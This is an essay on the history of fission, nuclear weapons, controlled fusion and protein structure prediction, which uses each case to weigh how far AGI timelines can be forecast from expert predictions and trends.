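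Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) examined four decades of opinion about atomic energy and asked why fission came as such a surprise. One reason is that the specialists had the relevant knowledge but did not put it together. Niels Bohr, for example, already pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid, and a drop can divide. Anderson remarks that Bohr could have predicted fission but did not.

Szilard knew exactly what kind of ingredient he lacked, but this did not help him find it or judge how close it was. He became discouraged one day before the breakthrough he was waiting for. Wilbur Wright had similarly become discouraged in 1901, with two years of work left before his own breakthrough.

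### The multiplication factor

A chain reaction required the splitting nucleus to release neutrons, and Anderson stresses that nothing known in January 1939 guaranteed that it would. Within about three months, groups in New York and Paris found that it did. Later measurements gave an average of about two and a half neutrons per fission.

Many of those neutrons go to waste. Some escape from the material, some disappear into uranium nuclei without splitting them, and others disappear into whatever else is present. Physicists therefore use the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. A thousand neutrons become 1,000 × kⁿ after n generations:

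| k | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | fewer than 1 | practically none |
| 0.99 | 366 | fewer than 1 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 2,705 | about 21 million |

When k is 0.99, each starting neutron leads to about a hundred neutrons in total, counting itself (1 ÷ (1 − 0.99)), before the reaction dies out. Raising k by 2%, to 1.01, turns an inert pile of uranium into a working reactor, in which the number of neutrons keeps growing until the material changes or someone intervenes.

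Size matters because neutrons escape through the surface, and a larger pile has less surface for its volume. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard saw that a sustained reaction would need enough of the element. The pile also needs a material that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. Szilard, Fermi and Anderson found that the hydrogen in water absorbed too many neutrons for a chain reaction in natural uranium. In July 1939 Szilard proposed graphite, a form of carbon, and they later tested it with the help of $6,000 that he and two other Hungarian physicists had obtained from the US government.

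To test graphite, Fermi and Anderson stacked a ton and a half of graphite bricks around a neutron source and used rhodium foil to detect the neutrons. The radioactivity in the foil halved every 44 seconds, so Fermi had to run down the corridor with it to reach the counter in time. The graphite turned out to absorb few enough neutrons.

In the autumn of 1941, Fermi's team packed uranium oxide into tins, built it into a graphite column eleven feet high, and measured k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one, at 0.87. Anderson recalls that the prospects of getting k above 1 still looked fairly good, because they could use purer materials, denser uranium and a better arrangement. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, the team raised k to about 1.0006. At that rate the number of neutrons doubled roughly every 1,155 generations, which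 took about two minutes. The growth was slow enough to control because a small share of neutrons emerge several seconds after the fission that produced them.

The reactor started suddenly, but its builders were not surprised, because for over a year they had been able to measure how far they were from a self-sustaining reaction. The Wrights had about as long between their 1902 glider and their first powered flight. Outsiders had no warning, because Szilard had persuaded American physicists to stop publishing their uranium results.

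### Fermi's ten per cent

In the essay that quotes Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away, Yudkowsky writes that Fermi voiced "90% confidence" in 1939 that nobody could use uranium to sustain a chain reaction. He believes Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years away, but notes that he lost the source.

The 90% comes from a story Szilard told some twenty years later, in recollections published after his death. Early in 1939, soon after hearing about fission, Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that they should keep the research secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons, and then perhaps someone could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might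 die of it.

Yudkowsky correctly converts a 10% chance of success into a 90% chance of failure, but "90% confidence" that something is impossible sounds like a settled judgement. Fermi was giving rough odds, in conversation, on a fact that nobody had yet measured. If Szilard remembered correctly, Fermi gave a low probability to something that turned out to be possible. As with Wilbur's fifty-year prediction, we can't tell from that single case whether he misjudged the odds.

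*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, retells the exchange and asks what physical argument Fermi could have had. It places the exchange directly after Szilard's idea of 1933, without dating it, and has Fermi wanting to publish when Hitler was Germany's "new chancellor". The exchange took place in 1939, when Hitler had been in power for six years. The date matters because Fermi was responding to a discovery only weeks old.

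Fermi's doubt also had a physical basis. Physicists did not yet know whether fission released neutrons, and even if it did, a pile might lose too many of them to sustain a chain reaction. The second worry was serious, since natural uranium could not sustain a chain reaction with ordinary water and could only just do so with very pure graphite. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that people can always invent plausible excuses for Fermi, such as the fact that the Earth had never exploded in a chain reaction. That is true of some excuses, but the risk of losing too many neutrons was real.

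They also say that Fermi remained a sceptic almost until the reactor ran. Anderson, who worked with him, gives a different impression. On 26 January 1939 Fermi suggested at a conference in Washington that fission might release neutrons. Three days later he was back in New York with a list of experiments to do at once, and in March he went to brief the US Navy. When other physicists at Columbia University turned to separating the rarer form of uranium, he told Anderson to stay with natural uranium because, he said, "We'll be the first to make the chain reaction."

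So the story is weak evidence that experts can't foresee what is coming, but better evidence for Rabi's point that whether to take precautions depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Szilard liked to joke that Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard himself thought it conservative to assume it would work and prepare for it.

### Russell's argument from Szilard's one day

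Stuart Russell, who doubts that current AI designs will be enough, has used Rutherford and Szilard to argue that the missing ideas could arrive suddenly. In a 2014 debate on the website Edge, he responded to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's suggestion that the wait could be centuries. Russell pointed out that Szilard had his idea the day after Rutherford's remark, and wrote that sometimes only hours separate an authority calling something impossible from the insight that makes it possible. He added that this did not prove AI would end the world.

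In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell writes that people cannot protect themselves "simply by betting against human ingenuity". If an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, we would not wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because we couldn't say beforehand how long it would take to find one. The same argument for preparing early would apply to AGI even if it were decades away.

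The NZ Herald, reporting Russell's version of the story, notes that the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki twelve years after Szilard worked out "how to do it". *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) cites Rutherford's remark and says that we face similar uncertainty about AI today.

But Szilard had not worked out how to do it in 1933. He had worked out that a chain reaction would be possible if a suitable element existed. The full sequence looks like this:

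| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Rutherford's remark | 11 September 1933 | |
| Szilard's idea | about 12 September 1933 | about a day |
| Discovery of fission | 22 December 1938 | 5 years 3 months |
| First reactor | 2 December 1942 | 3 years 11 months |
| First bomb test | 16 July 1945 | 2 years 7 months |

Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, the step that took a day, probably had the least effect on when the reactor arrived. If he had never thought of it, somebody else would almost certainly have done so in early 1939. Fermi raised the possibility of neutron emission within weeks of hearing about fission, physicists at the Washington meeting rushed to telephone their laboratories, and the Paris group was soon doing similar experiments. Szilard's later work may have mattered more, because he pushed for graphite and found the first government money.

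The missing ingredient between 1933 and 1938 was the knowledge that uranium splits, and its discovery is a better example for Russell's argument than the one he uses. On 21 December 1938 Leo Szilard, who had looked hardest for a chain reaction, thought his patent was no longer worth keeping. The next day Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists who were not looking for a chain reaction, submitted the result he needed. Nobody could have predicted that result from a trend. This supports Russell's claim that a missing ingredient can turn up without warning. It does not support the idea that the finished technology follows at once, since physicists needed almost four more years to build a reactor, even with a wartime government's help.

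### A jump of seven thousand years

Nuclear weapons are also a standard example of a discontinuity, a jump in a trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compared explosives by how much TNT would match a kilogram of each. On this measure, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about seven thousand years ahead of the trend. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive of 1945 at 4,500 times the strength of TNT, up from less than twice in 1940.

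The number is so large partly because the bomb was so powerful and partly because earlier progress was so slow, as a rough calculation shows. Gunpowder has about half the strength of TNT, and the best chemical explosive before the bomb had about 1.8 times its strength, so explosives improved by a factor of 3.6 in roughly 1,140 years. Going from 1.8 to the bomb's 4,500 takes a further factor of 2,500. At the old rate, that would need 1,140 × ln 2,500 ÷ ln 3.6 years, or about 7,000. AI Impacts still gets more than 3,000 years if it assumes a straight-line trend or leaves out the early gunpowder figure.

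The available cost estimates, though shaky, show no such jump in explosive energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to manufacture, or $111,000 with development costs shared among the nine bombs built by 1946. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate, another common explosive, about $5,600 for the same energy. The bomb's manufacturing cost rests on an anecdote, and the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear ones include the rest of the weapon.

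*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares weapons by cost per person killed and finds that the wartime atomic bombs were already competitive with firebombing, even with development costs included. By 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred of them, they were about ten times cheaper. Whether nuclear weapons arrived with a jump therefore depends on what one measures and when.

The jump in power per kilogram is also easy to confuse with the sharp threshold at k = 1. Grace points out that Yudkowsky's comparison between nuclear physics and AI concerns the threshold, where a pile goes from nearly inert to highly reactive as people add material. Explosive power jumped because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. Someone who thinks AI could improve itself in a runaway process needs an argument, which can't be drawn from the record of explosives, that AI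 has something like k.

### Why fission moved quickly once it was found

Physicists could calculate whether a reactor would work once they had measured how many neutrons each fission released and how many the materials absorbed. These few measurements could settle the main question even for people who had disagreed in January 1939, but nobody has a comparable measurement for AGI.

The threshold also made it easy for the Chicago team to tell when they had succeeded. Once k passed 1, the neutron count kept rising without an outside source, and everyone in the room could hear the counters speed up. A new method for AGI might instead improve many abilities a little without taking any of them past an obvious threshold.

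Finally, a government at war paid for the work. In 1939 Szilard and his colleagues were asking officials for $6,000. In 1941 most members of the US Uranium Committee doubted that atomic power would come in time to affect the war, but their outlook changed as research in America and Britain made a bomb look more practical. The government announced an "all-out" effort on 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* puts the eventual spending at roughly 1% of America's 1943 GDP, spread over a few years.

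Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin, so German physicists had the missing fact as early as anyone. But in 1941 Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite would not work as a moderator, which left the Germans dependent on scarce heavy water. The army gave up control of the project in 1942, and funding stayed small. When the war in Europe ended in 1945, more than six years after the discovery of fission, Germany still had no working reactor.

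## Controlled fusion and its postponed dates

Physicists fused atomic nuclei in the laboratory before anyone knew that uranium could split. In 1934 Rutherford, Mark Oliphant and Paul Harteck fired nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, at other deuterium nuclei, and some fused. By 1939 Hans Bethe had worked out which fusion reactions power the Sun, and in 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb. Fission plants have sold electricity since the 1950s, but no fusion machine has produced more electricity than it used.

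Because the predicted dates kept moving, people joke that fusion is always thirty years away (or twenty, in some versions). Whether this is a warning for AGI depends on why the dates moved.

### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

Most designs use deuterium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, they make a helium nucleus, which carries off 3.5 MeV, and a neutron, which carries off 14.1 MeV. The nuclei repel each other, just as Rutherford's protons and lithium nuclei did, so most collisions don't lead to fusion. Researchers deal with this by heating the fuel until it becomes a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. A nucleus that doesn't fuse in one collision is still moving fast and may fuse in a later one, provided the plasma holds together and stays hot.

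John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out in 1955 how hot and how well insulated the plasma must be. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) retrace his reasoning in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. A hot plasma loses energy as X-rays, while the helium nuclei produced by fusion stay inside a deuterium-tritium plasma and heat it. Both the loss and the heating rise with the square of the density, so density doesn't affect which is larger. Below about 4.3 thousand electronvolts (keV), or 50 million degrees Celsius, the X-rays carry away more energy than the helium supplies.

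Heat also leaks out through the edge of the plasma. Physicists describe the leak by the energy confinement time, which is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which it escapes. If we ignore the X-rays, the plasma keeps itself hot without outside help when

n × T × τ = 12T² ÷ (R × 3,500 keV)

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature in keV, τ is the confinement time in seconds, and R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. Between about 10 and 20 keV, R rises roughly with the square of T, so the right-hand side stays close to 3 × 10²¹. Researchers use the left-hand side, called the triple product, to measure how close a machine is to meeting this condition.

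Longer confinement can make up for low density, but raising the temperature beyond the useful range increases the triple product without adding much fusion. TFTR, an American machine, set the triple product record for its type in 1995 with a plasma at 43 keV, but its fusion power was only 16% of the heating power. Two years later JET, a European machine in England, reached 63% with a triple product about 40% lower.

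Those percentages are values of the scientific gain, Q, which is the fusion power divided by the heating power delivered to the fuel. The helium carries a fifth of the fusion energy, so at Q = 5 it heats the plasma as much as the machine does. To reach a given Q, a plasma therefore needs Q ÷ (Q + 5) of the triple product required for full self-heating. This fraction is a sixth at Q = 1, two thirds at Q = 10 and four fifths at Q = 20.

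Q leaves out the electricity needed to run the lasers, magnets, pumps and refrigerators, and the losses in turning heat into electricity. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant would probably need a Q of at least 20 if magnets hold the plasma, and at least 100 if lasers compress it.

### One laser shot, counted twice

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California uses the second method. Its 192 laser beams heat a small metal can, and X-rays from the can crush a capsule of fuel so fast that the fuel fuses before it flies apart. The burn lasts about a tenth of a billionth of a second.

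On 5 December 2022, a NIF shot became the first controlled fusion experiment to pass Q = 1. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) gives the energies in megajoules (MJ), including the electricity drawn from the grid. The second column uses the same electricity figure for the record shot of April 2025.

| | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laser energy on the target | 2.05 MJ | 2.08 MJ |
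| Fusion energy released | about 3.1 MJ | 8.6 MJ |
| Scientific gain | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Electricity drawn | 300–400 MJ | 300–400 MJ (assumed) |
| Fusion energy as a share of that electricity | about 1% | 2–3% |

The fusion energy in the first shot would have boiled about nine litres of water. The fuel released 1.5 times as much energy as the lasers delivered, but the building used roughly a hundred times more energy than the fuel released.

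If a power station with a laser like NIF's turned 40% of the heat into electricity, each shot would have to release 750 to 1,000 MJ just to power the next one, about a hundred times the record yield. The station would also have to fire several times a second. More efficient lasers would lower the energy requirement a great deal. The US government built NIF mainly to study nuclear weapons, so saving electricity was not a design goal.

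The same accounting applies to ITER, a tokamak that 35 nations are building at Cadarache in southern France. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the plasma away from the walls. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), ITER should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10, but may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run. At 40% efficiency, 500 megawatts of heat would make 200 megawatts of electricity. ITER won't have a turbine, but even with one it would use more electricity than it generated.

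### Seventy years of forecasts

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic energy programme, made the best-known early forecast of controlled fusion. In August 1955, as president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, he predicted that within two decades somebody would find a way to release fusion energy under control. Bhabha was known for his research on cosmic rays and did not work on fusion. Much fusion research was still secret at the time.

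In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a much more careful programme plan. The planners described five levels of funding and gave dates for a demonstration power plant under four of them: 2005 with moderate budget growth, 1998 and 1993 with faster growth, and 1990 with the most money they thought the programme could usefully spend. With flat funding, they thought there might never be a plant.

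ITER's partners signed their agreement in 2006. World Nuclear News gives 2018 as the original target for first plasma. *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports a delay of about 18 years to the current target of 2034, which implies an original date of 2016. Both 2016 and 2018 were official targets at some point. In 2016 ITER's council moved first plasma to 2025, and in 2024 the project replaced that schedule too.

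Private companies now give the earliest dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a Massachusetts company, is building a tokamak called SPARC. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said in Zawya's *Fusion could anchor future clean energy mix, says CFS CEO* that SPARC should pass Q = 1 in 2027 and a 400-megawatt power plant should follow in the early 2030s. The company's marketing chief said in the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026) that part of his job was to correct the thirty-year myth, because fusion is "actually two years away". He meant switching on SPARC, which will not generate electricity. Helion, a company in Washington state, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Pacific Fusion, founded in 2023, told POWER that it has a credible chance of high-gain fusion this decade.

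| Forecast made | By | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | A method of controlled fusion by about 1975 | Q above 1 in 2022; no net electricity |
| 1976 | US planners | Demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005, if budgets grew | Budgets fell; no plant |
| 2009 | NIF | Ignition by the end of September 2012 | Q above 1 in December 2022 |
| 2016 | ITER | First plasma in 2025, deuterium-tritium fuel in 2035 | Replaced in 2024 |
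| 2021 | CFS | SPARC passes Q = 1 in 2025 | Not finished |
| 2023 | Helion | Electricity for Microsoft from 2028 | Not yet due |
| 2024 | ITER | Research from 2034, deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039 | Not yet due |
| 2026 | CFS | SPARC passes Q = 1 in 2027; power plant in the early 2030s | Not yet due |

Every forecast in the table whose date has passed was too early, apart from the American plan, whose conditions nobody met. The size of the error depends on what counts as success. Bhabha predicted a method for releasing fusion energy under control. JET released 1.7 megawatts in 1991, sixteen years after his deadline, and NIF passed Q = 1 forty-seven years after it. But he clearly had power stations in mind, because he also said that fusion would solve the world's energy problems for good. By that standard, his forecast is still unfulfilled.

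The joke describes a forecast that makes some sense. As with Wilbur Wright's fifty years, someone who gives fusion a one-in-thirty chance each year will always put the average wait at thirty years. If that had been the true chance since 1955, the probability of still waiting today would be about 9%. That is low enough to suggest that "thirty years" was too optimistic, but not to prove it.

### Where fusion stands now

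NIF is still the only machine to have passed Q = 1. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Achieving Fusion Ignition* lists NIF's eleventh success on 20 June 2026, with 7.9 MJ of fusion energy and a gain of about 3.8. A Russian-language report from November, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), still gives the 8.6 MJ of April 2025 as the record. It also describes a change to the capsule's carbon shell, which contains a little tungsten to shield the fuel from X-rays. The tungsten used to form a layer with sharp edges, which seem to have helped the shell mix with the fuel. When the researchers made the tungsten concentration rise and fall gradually, they got up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as in the nearest comparable shot.

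In July 2026, ITER's builders lowered the sixth of the machine's nine sections into place, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News. In October they received their last large component, sixteen years after manufacture of Europe's share began. The dates of 2034 and 2039 have not changed since 2024.

CFS had finished about 80% of SPARC by July, when it raised another $1 billion. Mumgaard said then that he had no update on the completion date and that commercial fusion would reach the grid "in the 2030s" (POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). In February he had said the early 2030s. The change in wording may mean nothing, but it is consistent with a delay. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), which the company published in August, argues that SPARC will be the next machine to exceed Q = 1. Pacific Fusion broke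 ground on its research site in New Mexico the same month (NNSA, 2026).

SPARC can be much smaller than ITER because its magnets are designed to produce a stronger field. The plasma pressure a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of the field's strength, and fusion power per cubic metre rises with the square of the pressure, so power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field. SPARC's designers plan a field of about 12.2 tesla, against ITER's 5.3. Other things being equal, that gives (12.2 ÷ 5.3)⁴, or about 28 times as much power from each cubic metre. The magnets use superconductors that physicists discovered in the late 1980s but that manufacturers could sell as long tapes only much later. The tape is an enabling condition in the same sense as the Wrights' light engine, and most of its development took place outside fusion research.

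### A steep curve and a receding date

For about 25 years fusion researchers improved their machines at a remarkable rate. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, collected the results, and the tokamak records include these:

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1974 | TFR, France | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
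| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET, Europe | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

The triple product rose about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995, doubling every 1.7 years on average. Computer chips improved more slowly over the same period. Meanwhile, the projected date for a power plant moved from 1975 to the 1990s and then into the 21st century.

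Progress was already slowing. The average doubling time was about eleven months up to 1978 and 3.4 years after that. Someone extending the slower trend in 1995 would have predicted that a tokamak would reach ITER's target of 7.4 × 10²¹, about nine times TFTR's 1995 record, in 2006. No tokamak has yet beaten that record. Wurzel and Hsu now expect SPARC to beat it in 2027 and ITER to reach its target in 2039.

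The trend stopped because it had depended partly on building larger machines, and the next one was so large that no single country wanted to pay for it. ITER's plasma will fill 840 cubic metres, six times the volume in the largest tokamak now running (24 Канал's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*). The partners first discussed the project in 1985 and began construction in 2010. JET has set records for total energy since the 1990s, including 69 MJ from one plasma in 2023, but by then its operators were preparing for ITER rather than trying to raise the gain.

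NIF's results followed almost the opposite pattern. Its best gain rose only from 0.01 in 2013 to 0.03 in 2020. It then reached 0.09 in February 2021 and 0.69 that August, an almost eightfold rise in six months, because the helium had begun to heat the surrounding fuel enough to spread the burn. Judged by the triple product, NIF was already close to the threshold in 2020, although the gain alone would have suggested that the project was stuck. Its shots in 2017 had already achieved a higher triple product than the shot of August 2021.

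Both histories are reasons for caution about forecasting AGI by extending a line on a chart. The measure has to capture what is still lacking, and whatever has raised the line has to remain affordable. Wurzel and Hsu warn against reading too much into gain, because a commercial plant also depends on economics and public acceptance.

### Why the dates moved

Fusion researchers often blame missed dates on a lack of money, and for the American plan of 1976 they have a good case. In 1980 Congress passed a law that called for a demonstration plant around the year 2000, but did not provide the budgets to match. After inflation, spending fell below even the level at which the planners had expected no plant. People who quote the plan as a failed forecast leave out that its dates depended on funding. But the shortfall doesn't show that the planners were right about what full funding would have achieved,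 and ITER is far behind schedule despite a budget of tens of billions of dollars.

The 1950s forecasts failed because nobody understood how plasmas behave. In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably produced fusion in a hot plasma. John Cockcroft, who had split lithium with Walton and now ran the laboratory, said he was 90% certain of it. Within months his staff found that the neutrons they had taken as evidence came from a few nuclei that instabilities had accelerated, and that the plasma was much cooler than they had thought. Other machines of the period leaked heat far faster than their designers had expected.

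Physicists also had good surprises. In 1982, German researchers found that a tokamak plasma with enough heating suddenly becomes calmer and holds its heat much better. ITER's design depends on this effect, but for over forty years nobody could reliably calculate how much heating it takes. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a team in Lausanne has now produced a model that can do so.

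Unexpected physics also delayed NIF. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) notes that a gain above one had been the goal since 2009. Computer models suggested that the lasers were powerful enough, but the capsules imploded less evenly than in the models, and the team spent ten years after its 2012 deadline finding out why.

ITER's problems have mostly been in construction. In late 2021, tests found leaks in the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the cold magnets. Stress in the metal and chlorine left over from silver plating had together cracked the cooling pipes. Sözcü reports that ITER decided to replace all 23 kilometres of pipe and lifted a finished section out of the pit. In early 2022, the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly over radiation shielding, according to Physics World. The magazine puts the cost of the latest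 delay at €5 billion.

Some of this was foreseeable. ITER's director general, Pietro Barabaschi, admitted in Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* that planning had been "too optimistic". He also told Gizmodo that the project had made clear since October 2020 that it could not meet the 2025 date. The official schedule kept that date until 2024, nearly four years after the project had ruled it out.

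ITER's managers also changed what they were promising. The first plasma of the 2016 plan was to be a brief, weak test of an incomplete machine, followed by years of further assembly. Under the new plan they will install more of the parts first and start with real research. ITER (2024) compares the two schedules:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 (brief test) | 2034 (research) | 9 years |
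| Deuterium-only fusion | about 2035 | 2035 | about none |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Deuterium-tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

Newspapers reported a nine-year delay to ITER. Reaching a Q of 10 requires tritium, though, and operation with tritium was delayed by four years. Forecasts of AGI are open to the same confusion, because a company can announce or postpone "AGI" by changing the test for whether it has been reached.

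### "AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion"

*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, makes its case by comparing two unnamed technologies. It predates ITER's 2024 schedule. By the post's account, scientists fully understand the physical laws behind technology A and all agree that an existing blueprint will work, and a worldwide consortium has tens of billions of dollars to build it. For technology B, nobody agrees on the underlying rules, and the general view is that existing blueprints will fail however far they are scaled up. Its largest projects cost tens of millions of dollars, which people often call too expensive.

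The author concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away. He or she gives fusion less than an even chance of "positive energy" by 2035, which was ITER's target date at the time.

One reader disagreed, arguing that AI should come first because fusion experts keep underestimating how long progress will take, while AI experts keep overestimating it. The author disputed the claim about AI experts, saying that people had been predicting machines that think like humans since Charles Babbage in the nineteenth century and had nearly always been too hopeful. There are examples to support both views, since forecasts of human-level AI from the 1960s failed badly, while more recent forecasts about particular tasks have often been too cautious.

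Another reader disputed the premises, arguing that politicians set fusion's budget, so its size is weak evidence of how hard the technology is. The reader also said that there was no agreement that tokamaks would provide useful energy, and that if ITER's whole construction cost counts for fusion, all the hardware AI researchers buy over the same years should count for AI, not just the cost of training one model. The author replied that perhaps 99% of people who have studied fusion think a tokamak can pass Q = 1 with current technology. That may well be right, but the post's conclusion is about commercial fusion, and the NIF shots show how far that is from passing Q = 1.

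A further reply was that known laws can be bad news, because they let physicists work out how hard fusion is and rule out most of the easy ways of doing it. Nobody can do the same for AGI, which could be harder or easier than people think. Somebody else cited Hitler's plan for a railway with rails three metres apart, which needed no new science but was never built, while inventions that nobody had planned changed the world. One commenter suggested that AGI may be more like a bomb than a reactor, since a reactor's builders have to keep the reaction under control, while AGI might sustain itself once it existed. The same commenter also offered a counterargument, that stars have been fusing nuclei for over 13 billion years and nobody has seen intelligence anywhere but on Earth.

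The post's test can also be applied to fission. In the summer of 1938, physicists had seen fusion in the laboratory and were close to explaining how it powers the Sun, while nobody knew that uranium could split. By the post's reasoning, fusion power should have come first, but Fermi's team had a working fission reactor within five years. Knowing the laws behind one technology is little help in predicting how long another will take when a single discovery could make the second one easy.

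Some of the premises are also out of date, and the one about budgets has reversed. CFS has raised $4 billion, which POWER reports is about 30% of all the capital fusion companies have ever raised, so the total is around $13 billion. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres over four years. Even if they spend only a fraction of that, AI now has the larger budget.

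There is also no general agreement that scaling will fail. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that it would be enough, but people who run leading AI companies have bet enormous sums that it will be. AI systems can now do many things that sceptics once thought would need new methods.

The premise about missing rules has held up better. Researchers can predict fairly well how a language model's text-prediction errors will fall as they add data and computing power, but they have no formula for how much of either AGI would need. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?*, which also compares the two fields, adds that fusion researchers at least know what problem they must solve.

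NIF achieved Q above 1 in 2022, thirteen years before the post's date for "positive energy" and by a different method from ITER's. If the post instead meant net electricity, the question is still open. ITER will miss the 2035 date because it won't use tritium until 2039.

### Hard engineering and cheap rivals

Fusion's delays are weak evidence that AGI's missing idea is far off, because the Sun and the hydrogen bomb had already shown that the reaction worked. Most of the wait has been for machines to be built. Researchers did lack a good understanding of plasmas and needed new ideas, including the tokamak. But they have had the tokamak since the 1950s, and most of the time since the 1990s has gone into funding and building larger ones.

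Fusion is more useful against the opposite view, that AGI needs no new idea, only much larger versions of present systems. Someone who holds this view is in roughly the position of a tokamak designer in 1995, with a measure of progress that has risen steeply for years and a next step that costs far more than the last. The fusion programme stalled at that point when governments hesitated to pay, but AI companies have so far found the money.

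Commercial fusion also has to compete on price, whereas the first AGI would still be AGI if it cost more to run than the people it could replace. A fusion plant sells electricity, which people can already get from gas, coal, fission, wind and sunlight, and solar panels alone fell in price by about 90% during the 2010s. Engineers could build a reactor that worked perfectly and still find no buyers. Wurzel and Hsu observe that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with weaker results so far than tokamaks and lasers, because they expect those designs to be cheaper or easier for the public to accept.

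## Protein structure prediction and AlphaFold

Protein structure prediction is about as old a problem as fusion power, and for decades biologists made little progress on the hardest proteins. At the end of 2020, Hassabis's company DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicted most protein shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. If AlphaFold 2 really was one new method, it is the most encouraging of the four cases for anyone who hopes that one new method could produce AGI.

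### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids (the sequence) cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape of a single protein takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes AlphaFold 2. By 2021, experimenters had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

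Christian Anfinsen, an American biochemist, gave people reason to think they could calculate a protein's shape instead. In 1961 he reported that an enzyme he had unfolded in a test tube could refold by itself. The enzyme has eight sulphur-bearing amino acids, which can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, and the chain formed the right pairs without help from a cell. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) describes the hypothesis he drew from such work, that under normal conditions a protein has a single most stable state and settles into it. If so, the amino acid sequence alone determines the shape, though there are important exceptions.

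In 1968 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain cannot find this state by trying every arrangement. Suppose each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take five positions, and the chain tries 100 billion arrangements per second. There are 5¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, so trying them all would take about 2.5 × 10⁵¹ years. Bouatta and colleagues give a round figure of 10⁵² years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, and most small proteins fold within seconds.

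Levinthal concluded that something must guide the chain. Biophysicists now picture a funnel, in which most starting shapes lead down to the final one. The number of possible arrangements was therefore a poor measure of the problem's difficulty, because no blind search is needed. Go, a board game with about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, is similar. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional in March 2016. Until that year, according to Bouatta and colleagues, experts had agreed that a program able to do this was at least a decade away.

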